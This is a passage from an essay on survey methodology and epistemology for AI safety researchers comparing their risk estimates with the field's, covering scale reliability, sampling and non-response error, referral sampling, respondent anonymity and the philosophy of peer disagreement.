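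A researcher who chooses her own definitions can end up with numbers that only appear comparable with other people's. Alexander gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034, close to the Summit attendees' median date of 2033, but the two forecasts use different definitions. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Summit definition also included physical jobs, which led several attendees to give later dates. On a shared definition, Alexander would probably expect AGI later than the attendees do.

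Alexander also invited readers to fill in their own numbers for the same questions and said he would report the results. With enough answers, such a form could let a researcher record their views as precisely as in a written statement and compare them with a group's, though the group would consist of people who read Alexander's blog.

### What a good scale needs

Anyone who combines several answers into one score assumes that the answers measure the same thing. Survey designers have several ways to make this more likely and to check it.

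Each question should contain only one idea. One survey about attitudes to AI risk offered the answer "AI safety is important, but my comparative advantage lies elsewhere", and a respondent complained that people might agree with only half of it. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* also combined two ideas in its statement that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering, which covered both animals and digital minds. CaML told people to agree if they thought either was neglected. This makes the answers consistent, but one person may agree because of animals and another because of digital minds.

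Definitions matter as much as the number of ideas. The survey about attitudes to AI risk defined transformative AI as AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. A respondent pointed out that existing computers might already count. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that they do and, if they don't, a 20% chance that something else will within 80 years. Her probability of transformative AI is then 40% today and 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52% in 80 years. If the form makes her round both to 50%, she will seem to think that transformative AI either exists already or won't arrive in the next 80 years.

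People also need separate answers for "neutral" and "unsure". On whether AI could be conscious, one person might have studied the arguments and found them evenly balanced, while another has never thought about it. If both choose the middle of the scale, their answers will look the same. One reader of CaML's polls had this kind of trouble with questions about animal suffering. He thought the moral weight of a shrimp could be anything from 1 to a trillionth, and said he had basically no clue whether it was trivial.

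The same problem affects probabilities. In reply to Christiano's estimates, another commenter gave a 31% chance of doom, a 36% chance that things would be fine, and a 33% chance of outcomes that fit neither category. If a survey had offered only the first two options and he had divided the 33% between them in proportion, his p(doom) would have become 31/67, or 46%. That would have moved him from slightly above the Summit median to near the top of the central half.

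The questions on one scale should also vary together: people who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. A common measure of this is Cronbach's alpha, which is 0 when answers have nothing in common and 1 when they match perfectly. If a scale has *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, and the answers to each are about equally spread out, then

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

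In the Summit survey, the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates was only 0.25 in absolute value. A scale combining the two questions would have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40, well below the 0.7 that researchers often look for. So it would be a mistake to combine the two answers into a single score for worry, at least for this group.

A high alpha isn't enough either, because a long quiz can have one even if its questions have little to do with one another. With 20 questions, an average correlation of only 0.11 between them gives an alpha of 0.71.

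Answers should also be stable. To check this, scale designers ask the same people again after a few weeks, when they have probably forgotten their answers but haven't learned much since. Christiano warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, even without new evidence. In the Summit survey, those answers would range from somewhat above the median (33%) to the top quarter (66%).

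A researcher also needs a comparison sample, because her score alone doesn't show where her colleagues stand. Keaton's compass shows results from almost 600 anonymous responses, but people who take an online quiz about AI may differ greatly from people who work on it. The AI Safety Compass shows the positions of AI models, but these can't replace a sample of colleagues, because Kauk found that the models differ from one another much less than researchers do.

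### Factor analysis

Factor analysis is a way to find out how many attitudes a set of questions measures. It starts with the correlations between people's answers. Suppose people who expect an AI takeover also tend to think that AI will deceive its users and resist being switched off. One underlying attitude, such as a general distrust of AI, might explain all three answers. An analyst looks for the smallest number of these attitudes, called factors, that can reproduce the correlations reasonably well.

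Each question has a loading, which in a simple case is the correlation between its answers and the factor. If a single factor explains everything that two questions have in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings. Suppose the correlations are:

- takeover and deception: 0.72
- takeover and resisting shutdown: 0.63
- deception and resisting shutdown: 0.56

The squared loading for takeover is then 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for deception and 0.7 for resisting shutdown. All three questions are good measures of the factor. Suppose a fourth question, on whether companies should publish their model weights, has a correlation of only 0.09 with the takeover question. Its loading would be 0.09 / 0.9 = 0.1, so it should go on a different scale.

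A real analysis needs more questions than this, because a single factor can usually fit the answers to three. It also needs more respondents, preferably hundreds, because correlations in small samples are unreliable. The analyst still has to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them. Someone else might call the "distrust of AI" factor "pessimism".

The results also depend on who answered. If everyone in a sample thinks AI takeover is likely, answers to that question hardly vary, so they can't correlate strongly with anything else. Scales that work well for the public may therefore work badly for AI safety researchers.

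The announcement of the six-scale quiz doesn't include a factor analysis or a retest, and neither does the start page of the AI Safety Compass. Dahlgren chose her questions by thinking about what matters, and Bensinger offered his chart only as a way to start conversations. These tools may still be useful for finding disagreements, but a small difference between two people's scores is weak evidence that their views differ.

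### How different people get the same score

Such tests matter, for example, for the axis from scepticism about AI risks to support for safety research, because it combines a belief about how dangerous AI is with a view on how much priority safety research should get. The AI Impacts results suggest that these don't always go together.

Suppose a quiz measures this axis with two statements, each scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and averages the answers:

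| Person | "AI could well cause extinction" | "Safety research deserves much more priority" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An academic who wants today's systems to be more reliable | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| A campaigner who thinks only a ban on advanced AI would help | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| A newcomer with no opinion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The academic and the campaigner disagree with each other as strongly as possible about both statements, but they and the newcomer all get the same score. A second axis separates the three only if they also differ on access to AI. If they all think that companies should publish some models and not others, they could share the same point on the chart.

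More questions wouldn't solve this if the quiz still averaged beliefs about danger with views on research. Using a separate axis for each would help, as would showing people their answers along with their position.

People can give the same answer to a question for different reasons. Bensinger thought technical research was probably less useful than policy work for preventing AI catastrophes. A reader asked whether this was because he expected powerful AI too soon for research to help, or because he doubted that technical alignment would work at all. Having more time might persuade someone with the first reason to switch back to research, but not someone with the second.

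### A procedure for comparing one's views

For a researcher who wants to know how common her view is, a published survey is usually better than a quiz, because it has a known question and a known group of respondents. She can use one like this:

1. **Copy the question.** Choose a survey of the relevant group and copy its wording, definitions and answer format exactly.
2. **Answer before looking at the results.** Bensinger put his own answers behind a separate link for this reason. Anyone who already knows the results should note that down.
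3. **Record the date and a range.** Write down a best estimate, a low figure, a high figure and any assumptions that the question leaves open. Note whether the estimate is borrowed from someone else.
4. **Answer again a few weeks later,** without checking the first answer. If the new estimate is outside the range, the range was too narrow.
5. **Find the percentile.** Look up what share of the respondents gave a lower answer.

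The low and high figures need a clear meaning. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. From these, she could estimate the chance of rolling a star as 1/3, but it could be as low as 1/6, if none of the hidden sides has a star, or as high as 4/6, if all three do. Similarly, a researcher's low figure could include only the routes to catastrophe she has good evidence for, and her high figure could include all those she can't rule out.

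This range describes one person's uncertainty, not the disagreement within a group. A commenter on the Summit survey noted that Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had given a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, a spread of 168 years. The Summit attendees' dates for a 50% chance of AGI were all between 2027 and 2045, but each attendee may have been about as uncertain as Kokotajlo.

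### A worked example

Take the researcher who puts the risk at 10%. She wants to compare herself with AI researchers at large, so she copies the question about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). She fills in her answers first and then adds the survey's results:

| Outcome | Her answer | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
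| Extremely good | 25% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 10% | 5% | 9% |

Her 10% for an extremely bad outcome is twice the median but almost the same as the mean. She also gives an extremely good outcome two and a half times the median probability, so she isn't simply more pessimistic than her colleagues. Each median comes from a separate ranking of the answers, so the five add up to only 75%, and no respondent could have given all of them.

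For the extremely bad outcome, she records a range of 5% to 25%. She also notes that she expects governments to introduce some regulation, which the question doesn't mention. Three weeks later, without looking at her notes, she answers 12%. This is within her range, so she keeps 10% as her best estimate.

She can now read off her position from three of the survey's results:

| Her figure | Share of respondents who gave at least this much | Her percentile |
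|---|---|---|
| Low: 5% | 58% | 42nd |
| Best: 10% | 38% | 62nd |
| High: 25% | 10% | 90th |

So her best estimate is higher than 62% of respondents' estimates. But her range runs from slightly below the middle of the group to the top tenth, and would be that wide even if the survey had measured the group's views perfectly. To place a figure that the published results don't cover, such as her second answer of 12%, she can count how many answers are lower in the anonymised data that AI Impacts has released.

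She then answers the Summit question. Because it covers every cause and not just AI, she raises her estimate to 15%, with a range of 6% to 35%. That puts her at or slightly above the 25th percentile of the attendees' answers, which was 14%. The low end of her range is close to the lowest answer, 5%, and the high end is above the median.

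## How exactly can a position be known in a small, divided field?

The researcher's 15% puts her at about the 25th percentile of the 59 Summit answers, but her percentile in the AI safety community could be quite different. The 59 respondents may be unrepresentative by chance, or because worried people were more likely to be invited and to answer. People also disagree about exactly who belongs to the community. The error from chance is the easiest of these to calculate, but it is often the smallest.

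### Random error

Even a perfectly random sample will usually contain slightly too many worried people or slightly too few. If a share *p* of *n* respondents gave lower answers than hers, the standard error of her percentile, meaning the typical size of this random error, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If a researcher is at the median of 59 answers, the standard error of her estimated percentile is 6.5 points. In about 95% of random samples, the estimate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so her true position could be anywhere from the 37th percentile to the 63rd, a margin of about 13 points either way. At the 25th percentile, the margin is 11 points. These figures treat the Summit attendees as a random sample of the community, which they weren't.

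Larger samples improve precision slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many people. AI Impacts had 1,321 answers to its general question about extinction, 22 times as many as the Summit survey. A 10% estimate is at the 53rd percentile of those answers, plus or minus 2.7 points.

In a small field, a survey can cover a large part of the whole group, which leaves less room for luck. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the standard error by the finite-population correction,

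√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the size of the group. If the AI safety community has 1,100 members, the correction only reduces the Summit margin from 12.8 points to 12.4. It matters more for Bensinger's 2021 survey, which had 44 replies from about 117 people. There the margin at the median falls from 15 points to 12. But this is the margin for the views of those 117 people, not of everyone who works on AI safety.

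To know her percentile to within 5 points, the researcher would need 384 randomly chosen respondents in a very large field. In a field of 1,100, she would need 285, about a quarter of the community, and everyone chosen would have to reply. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers had about 125 respondents, who were volunteers.

The margins above apply to one answer, chosen in advance. The researcher also wants to look up the ends of her range, 6% and 35%, and each extra figure is another chance to be unlucky. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin that covers every possible answer at once. With at least 95% probability, no percentile on the whole curve is off by more than

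√(ln(2/0.05) / (2*n*)).

This is 18 points for 59 respondents and 4 points for 1,321. The inequality makes no assumption about how opinions are distributed, so it also holds if the field has two camps.

### The people who didn't answer

Non-response can do far more damage. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, work out how much for election polls, and the same reasoning applies to percentiles. If a share *r* of a group replied, and a share *p* of those gave lower answers than the researcher's, then *rp* of the whole group certainly did. The other 1 − *r* might all be below her or all above her. So the true share lies between

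*rp* and *rp* + 1 − *r*.

Bensinger's survey had a 38% response rate, so someone at the median of its respondents could be anywhere from the 19th to the 81st percentile of everyone invited. The AI Impacts survey had a 15% response rate, so the range there runs from the 7.5th to the 92.5th percentile. Bensinger's range is narrower even though his survey had only 44 respondents, because the width depends only on the response rate. The published Summit results don't include a response rate, so nobody can calculate the equivalent range for them.

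If nothing is known about the people who didn't answer, Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the middle of the range. A researcher at the 62nd percentile of the AI Impacts respondents would then report that she was at the 52nd, give or take 42.5 points. That range would almost certainly include her true position, but it is too wide to tell her much.

This is a worst case, and elections suggest that the actual error is usually much smaller. Dominitz and Manski consider a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, for which callers tried more than 113,000 voters and reached 1,532. The pollsters gave a margin of error of 2.8 points, while Dominitz and Manski's method gives about 49. Chooi (2026) reports in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* that an average of 25 polls before that year's election put the Democrats 1.6 points ahead, and that they lost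 by 1.5. The average pointed to the wrong winner, but it was off by about 3 points on the lead.

To narrow the range, the researcher needs some reason to think that non-respondents aren't all on one side of her. If between *a* and *b* of them would have given lower answers than hers, the range shrinks to

*rp* + (1 − *r*)*a* to *rp* + (1 − *r*)*b*.

A researcher who answers 10% is at the 53rd percentile of respondents in the AI Impacts survey. If the share of non-respondents below her is within ten percentage points of the share of respondents below her, then between 44.5% and 61.5% of the whole group is below her.

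The ten points are a judgement rather than a measurement, but the worst case looks very unlikely. The vague invitation and the answers from people who had hardly thought about the subject both suggest that opinions about risk had little effect on who took part. AI Impacts adds that the 2016 round had a somewhat higher response rate but the same median chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that invitations with different logos and affiliations got similar response rates. If alarmed researchers were much keener to answer, at least one of these comparisons would probably have shown it.

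A direct check would be to pick 50 non-respondents at random and pursue them until almost all had answered a single question. Their answers would have a margin of error of about 14 points if they split evenly. Because non-respondents make up 85% of the group, the margin on the total would be about 12 points, compared with 42.5 in the worst case without the check.

### How a weak link shrinks a large sample

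The worst case assumes that opinion completely determines who answers. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows what happens if it only matters slightly. The error in a sample average is exactly

*ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the group that answered, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity the survey measures. For a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone's estimate is lower than the researcher's, *σ* is at most 0.5. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation across the whole group between answering the survey and having a lower estimate than hers. In a random sample with full response, *ρ* would be close to zero.

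Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate result. It is roughly

*f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / *ρ*².

If the AI Impacts response rate was 15% overall, the researcher is at the true median, and the correlation *ρ* is only 0.05, then the effective sample size is 0.15/0.85 × 400, or about 71. The 2,778 answers would be no more accurate than a random sample of that size. Her estimated percentile would be off by 6 points, while the usual formula would give a margin of error of only about 2 points.

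It doesn't take much to produce such a correlation:

| Correlation | Response rate among people below her | Response rate among people above her | Error in her percentile | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15.7% | 14.3% | 2.4 points | 441 |
| 0.05 | 16.8% | 13.2% | 6 points | 71 |
| 0.10 | 18.6% | 11.4% | 12 points | 18 |

Collecting more answers at the same response rate doesn't reduce this error, but it does shrink the margin of error that people calculate, which makes them overconfident in the result. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

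The correlations in American elections are even smaller, but they matter because the population is so large. Meng estimates that a correlation of about −0.005 between voting for Donald Trump and saying so in a 2016 survey would make 2.3 million answers only as informative as 400. Chooi found the same problem in a 2024 survey with 60,000 respondents. For predicting Trump's vote, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth only 19, and the 85 in Vermont were worth 12.

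Chooi corrected for much of this by using the correlation from 2016, which reduced the typical error in a state from 13 points to 5. That only works because election results show how everyone voted. No one will ever count every AI researcher's p(doom) in the same way, and Meng notes that the sample can't supply the correlation, since everyone in it answered. The researcher can only try several plausible values, as in the table.

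A small field has one advantage, because the error depends on the share of the group that answers, and getting answers from half of 1,100 people is more realistic than getting them from half of 18,000. With a 50% response rate, a correlation of 0.05 would put her percentile off by only 2.5 points.

*Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that this correlation captures only one aspect of a survey's quality. If a faulty question makes everyone say yes, even a perfect random sample will give the wrong answer, and anyone who works backwards from the error to its cause will blame a biased sample. Meng accepts that his formula only applies when answers can be taken at face value. This limits its use for p(doom) surveys, because the Summit attendees disagreed about what counts as disempowerment, and a higher response rate would not fix that.

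### Who counts as a member?

All these formulas assume a definite group, but the AI safety community has no membership list, and the figures behind the estimate of 1,100 are rough. Someone at a research centre listed with 10 technical staff said the real number was about 18. Someone at a broader institute, listed with 25, thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. It's also unclear whether trainees count as members. Technical safety fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the 2025 count for the whole field.

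Publication records give yet another set of totals. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers matched safety keywords but not ethics keywords. Only 1,233 of them had at least two papers in the dataset.

The choice between these groups can move a person's percentile a long way. If a share *w* of the field belongs to one group, and the researcher is at percentile *A* in that group and percentile *B* among everyone else, her overall percentile is

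*wA* + (1 − *w*)*B*.

For illustration, assume that 20% of the roughly 600 technical specialists give lower estimates than hers, compared with 60% of other safety authors, and that all 600 specialists are among Roytburg and Miller's authors:

| Who counts | People | Her percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Technical specialists only | 600 | 20th |
| Safety authors with at least two papers | 1,233 | 41st |
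| All safety authors | 9,634 | 58th |

She goes from clearly unworried to slightly worried, although nobody has changed their mind. More data wouldn't settle which row is right, because the rows are answers to different questions. The best she can do is choose the boundary that fits her purpose before looking at the results, then check whether another reasonable boundary would change her conclusion.

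A person's percentile is hardest to know exactly when they are in the middle of a divided field. If half the members give an estimate of about 2% and half give about 60%, anyone who says between 5% and 50% is at the 50th percentile. A survey that reaches two people from the low camp for every one from the high camp would put them at the 67th. Their percentile mostly measures the relative size of the camps. But a survey with either mix would correctly show that they are between the camps, which may be more useful to know.

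### Weighting

If a survey reaches too many people from one group, the analyst can give their answers less weight. This requires knowing how large each group is, which brings back the boundary problem. Weighting can also waste most of the sample.

Take the commenter's guess that the cluster of opinion behind the Summit accounts for about 30% of thinking on existential risk, and imagine that 50 of the 59 respondents came from it. To make the other nine represent 70% of the field, each of their answers would have to count 13 times as much as each of the others. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula for the effective size of a weighted sample is

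(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which gives about 18 people here. The margin at the median would grow from 13 points to 23.

Even 18 is optimistic, because Kish's figure accounts for uneven weights but not for any selection bias that remains after weighting. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains this limit and notes that Meng's version is meant to capture the remaining bias. Dominitz and Manski similarly point out that weighting can correct for one group being less likely to answer than another, but not for the people who answer being unusual members of their group. If the nine outsiders came to the Summit because they already got on well with the other 50, weighting would present their views as those of 70% of the field.

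Weighting is safer when a survey is only slightly unbalanced, but then it makes little difference. According to AI Impacts, women made up about a tenth of the population and were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited. If the share of women who answered below a given value differed from the share of men by 20 points, weighting women correctly would move that value's percentile by only about 0.7 points.

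### Sampling by referral

Epidemiologists and sociologists have had to study other groups without a membership list, such as people who inject drugs. Salganik and Heckathorn use jazz musicians as another example in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations* (2004), which develops a method called respondent-driven sampling. It works roughly like this:

1. The organisers choose a few members of the group to start with.
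2. Each respondent says how many other members they know, and gets a few coupons to pass on to some of them.
3. The people who receive coupons take the survey and get coupons of their own.
4. The analysts give less weight to people who know many members, because they were more likely to receive a coupon.

The weights can make a large difference. If two respondents have lower estimates than the researcher and know 40 members each, while three have higher estimates and know 10 each, the unweighted share with lower estimates is 40%. Weighting each respondent by 1 divided by the number of members they know reduces that share to (2/40) / (2/40 + 3/10), or 14%.

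Salganik and Heckathorn show that under certain conditions the estimates approach the truth as the sample grows, whoever the organisers start with. This method would be a big improvement on posting a link on a forum, and would reach people who don't read forums or attend summits.

A survey that recruits by referral would still need a lot of respondents. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* describes a simulation on 85 real networks, in which estimates from referral samples typically had 5 to 10 times the variance of those from a simple random sample. The usual confidence intervals were also too narrow. With that much variance, 300 AI safety researchers recruited by referral might give an estimate only as precise as one from 30 to 60 chosen at random.

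The weights depend on people knowing how many colleagues they have. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021) examined 53 samples in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* and found that people with more than 15 contacts reported their number imprecisely. Many AI safety researchers probably know more than 15 others, and they may disagree about who counts as a colleague.

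Referrals are also a problem in divided fields because people mostly refer others from their own camp. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. If the same were true of referrals and the two camps were equally large, 64% of the people reached in the third round from a safety researcher would still be on the safety side. By the sixth round this would fall to 54%, so long chains do reach a mix of both camps, but a small field may run out of willing people first. The links between the camps also depend on a few well-connected authors. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 most connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within a camp rose to 91%.

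### Ten questions at once

The researcher may also want to know whether her views are typical as a whole, not just on each question. Requiring her to be in the central half of the group on every question is too strict, because hardly anyone is. If ten answers were independent, the chance of being in the central half on all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, which is about one person in a community of 1,100.

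The US Air Force ran into this problem with clothes. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, used the measurements of 4,063 flying personnel to look for men who were average in ten ways that matter for clothing, such as height, chest and sleeve length. He counted anyone within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean as average, which is roughly the middle 25–30%. He started with the men of average height, kept those who also had an average chest, and so on:

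| Measurements so far | Men average on all of them | Number expected if the measurements were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| 2 | 302 | 266 |
| 3 | 143 | 82 |
| 5 | 28 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 |

Nobody was average on all ten. Daniels then looked at 100 measurements of one of the two men who had lasted until the ninth step. Only 62 were in the middle 40% of the population, so even one of the most average men in the Air Force was noticeably large or small in 38 ways.

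The last column, calculated from Daniels's figures for each measurement, shows the effect of correlation. Men of average height tend to have arms of average length, so more of them survived each step than independence would predict. Opinions can be correlated too, and how much this helps depends on the strength of the correlation. If answers follow bell curves and every pair of questions has the same correlation, the number of people in the central half on all ten questions is:

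| Correlation between questions | People typical on all ten, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 56 |
| 1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.25 between answers, like that between AGI dates and risk estimates at the Summit, would hardly reduce the share of people who fall outside the central half on at least one of the ten questions. Even a correlation of 0.8, which would be very high for ten separate opinions, would leave that share at about 94%.

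A researcher shouldn't be surprised to have a few unusual views. On ten questions, members of any group fall outside the middle half of answers on five, on average, whether or not the answers are correlated. If the answers are independent, 65% of people will also be in the top or bottom 5% on at least one question.

Correlation can also make a combination of fairly ordinary answers rare. Suppose the answers to two questions have a correlation of 0.8. About 57% of people have a more unusual pair of answers than someone who is one standard deviation above the mean on both. But someone who is one standard deviation above the mean on one question and one below on the other has a more unusual pair than 99% of people, even though each answer is just as close to the mean.

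### Anonymity in a small group

The researcher needs each respondent's full set of answers, not just the averages, to find out how rare her combination of views is. In a small field, publishing full sets of answers can reveal who gave them.

In a survey with 59 respondents and ten questions, each with five possible answers, a colleague who knows three of one respondent's answers, perhaps from conversations over lunch, can look for rows in the data that match. If all 125 possible combinations of three answers were equally common, there would be a 63% chance that only one row matched, and the colleague could then read the respondent's other seven answers. Real answers cluster, which gives people with common views some protection but makes people with rare views easier to find.

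Job details make respondents even easier to identify. Bensinger's chart of his 2021 results used colour to show each respondent's employer and shape to show whether they did technical or strategic work. This helps readers see how organisations differ, but if only one strategy researcher from an organisation took part, colleagues who know this can read off that person's estimate.

Averages can also reveal one person's answer. If the mean p(doom) is 30% for a team of five and 20% for the four who aren't managers, then the manager's answer is 5 × 30% − 4 × 20% = 70%.

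People who worry about being identified may refuse to answer or give a more respectable number. One respondent to a 2020 survey of AI safety researchers remembered worrying that he or the community would look weird if he gave 65% to things that he expected many reputable colleagues to give only 10%. He gave his real estimates anyway, and believed the survey was anonymous. Others might not, which would add to non-response or make the field look less divided than it is.

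Organisers can reduce the risk of identifying respondents by publishing ranges instead of exact answers, leaving out employers, and not reporting on groups below a minimum size. This makes weighting harder, because outsiders can no longer see where respondents work. A minimum group size usually hides less useful information than it seems to, since a random sample of five people from a large organisation has a margin of error of about 44 points at the median. More is lost when the five are the organisation's entire research staff, because their average has no sampling error, though their colleagues would also know exactly whose views it describes.

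## Should an unusual view be revised?

The researcher's 15% is at about the 25th percentile of the Summit answers. If that comparison is accurate, most AI safety leaders see more risk than she does. They may know something she doesn't, or be making a mistake she has avoided.

Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement. Kelly (2006) counts people as epistemic peers on a question if they are equally intelligent, honest and thorough, and have seen the same evidence and arguments.

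### The case for moving towards the group

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines splitting a restaurant bill with friends. He works out in his head that each person owes $43, but one friend gets $45. In past disagreements, the two have been right equally often, and neither is tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks he should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

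Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that favouring one's own answer leads to absurdity. He imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the official results:

1. Beforehand, you think that if you disagree about a race, each of you is equally likely to be right.
2. Suppose that when you do disagree, you may be 70% confident that you are right.
3. Then each disagreement is some evidence that you are the better judge, and after many disagreements you should be almost sure of it.
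4. But you have only compared your answers with your friend's, which can't reveal who made the mistakes.
5. So you should be no more than 50% confident that you are right.

People can still dismiss some answers. If Christensen's friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen could have kept his own answer, because a common-sense check is more reliable than mental arithmetic and his friend evidently hadn't made one. But he can't dismiss an answer of $45 just because he got $43. Similarly, the researcher can't dismiss a colleague's 60% just because her own reasoning gives 15%. She needs a reason that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning.

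*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes this furthest, arguing that a person's own conviction should count no more than that of any one peer. If Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure, an outsider who knows only these figures and that the two are equally good at identifying trees should say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally good, so they should say 60% too. If Adam then raised the figure because of the shape of the leaves, he would be counting the leaves twice, since they already contributed to his 80%.

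By this rule, if the 59 Summit attendees are the researcher's peers, her 15% should count for one-sixtieth of her final estimate. Their mean was 34%, so her estimate should rise to about 34%. If her peers are instead the AI researchers who answered AI Impacts' general question, whose mean was 16.2%, it should rise only to about 16%. The two questions differ somewhat, but the size of the revision depends mainly on whose judgement she considers as good as her own.

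Lewis admits that it can be hard to decide which experts are the right ones for a question. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it could. It's just as unclear whether extinction from AI is mainly a question for machine-learning researchers, safety researchers or forecasters.

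Elga answers that people have fewer peers than they think. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion, however clever Beth is. On this view, a researcher who rejects most of what MIRI's staff believe about AI needn't give their estimates equal weight. The drawback is that MIRI's staff needn't give her estimates equal weight either, so the argument for equal weight is weakest between the camps that disagree most.

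### The case for standing firm

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that giving peers equal weight leaves out the evidence they disagree about:

1. What it is reasonable to believe depends on all of a person's evidence, including both the original evidence and what other people made of it.
2. If peers must always split the difference, the original evidence no longer matters once they know each other's opinions.
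3. Two people who both misjudge the evidence could then make their mistake reasonable just by comparing notes. If it supports 30%, but one says 70% and the other 90%, they would settle on 80%.
4. This is too easy. The original evidence must still count, so someone who judged it correctly should move less than someone who didn't.

The obvious reply is that people can't tell from their own point of view whether they are the one who judged correctly. Christensen points out that if 17 arithmetic experts all disagreed with his calculation of his share of the bill, it would be irrational for him to stay just as confident, even if he was right.

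Kelly accepts much of this. He imagines a mathematician who has a sound proof, but whose colleagues all independently judge it unsound. He thinks she should become less confident, even though her colleagues are wrong. He also thinks that if enough peers judge the evidence independently, their opinions can outweigh it almost completely. So the main disagreement is about small groups, or large ones whose members have influenced one another. Kelly's argument supports someone with a proof more than someone with a p(doom), because the evidence about extinction is much weaker than a proof.

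Another reply is that both sides may be reasonable, so neither has to revise its view. Christensen tests this with two doctors who have seen the same evidence. One thinks a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment is 65% likely, and the other thinks it is 35% likely. He thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order the treatment while admitting that the evidence supports her colleague's view equally well. A researcher who wants governments to impose a costly pause on AI is in a similar position if she considers her opponents' estimates just as reasonable as her own.

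The advice to defer also creates a problem when applied to itself. Lewis concedes that only a minority of epistemologists accept views like his, so a modest person should apparently give up modesty. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) recommends moving toward the other side's view on many questions, but not on how to handle disagreement. Lewis makes the same exception, though he calls it inelegant.

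Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, makes a different case in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In outline:

1. A group tends to get a question right when its members can find the answer and benefit from acting on it.
2. An outsider can sometimes see that this isn't so, for example because the people who make the decisions gain nothing from making good ones.
3. In such cases the group's opinion is weak evidence, and an individual can sometimes do better.

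Lewis replies that the individual still has to explain why she would do better. The same bias may affect her, and even biased experts usually know more than she does. He also thinks that the best-known contrarians are right more often than chance would predict, but still wrong more often than not.

Each side of the debate about AI safety can explain away the other's views by pointing to its incentives. Staff at AI companies are paid to build the technology, which may make it harder for them to believe that it is dangerous. Safety organisations depend on donors who are worried about AI, which may make it harder for their staff to believe that it is safe. Both explanations could be true, and a researcher who applies only one will probably end up too confident.

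### A field that people joined because of their views

Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to choose the subject. Lewis suspects the latter, so he partly discounts the specialists' opinion.

The AI safety community's median has the same problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 students, self-selection gave the field 50 new researchers who were already worried and 18 who weren't. If the students' first impressions were unrelated to the real risk, those numbers would be the same whether AI was harmless or deadly.

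The median is therefore evidence of who joins the field and how several years of study and like-minded company affect their opinions. Changes of mind would be better evidence about the risk. If most of the 18 became worried and few of the 50 stopped worrying, the arguments would look stronger, although social pressure could produce the same changes.

The same doubt applies to the 932 students who didn't join. Only 50 of them, about 5%, were worried, compared with 10% of the original group. If some of the 932 became AI researchers, their lack of concern would partly reflect the departure of worried students, so a researcher can't correct for selection by ignoring the safety community and trusting everyone else.

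Ada-Maaria Hyvärinen, a data scientist in Finland, came across this selection when she tried to find out why her friends in effective altruism worried about AI. She asked what they had read before they were convinced, and the most common answer was roughly that they had always known it was important and had started reading for that reason.

She also found three people who had worked in machine learning before AI safety, and all three said Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. Hyvärinen had read it too, but it had made her take the risk less seriously. A survey of safety researchers would mostly reach readers who reacted to the book as the other three did.

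### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

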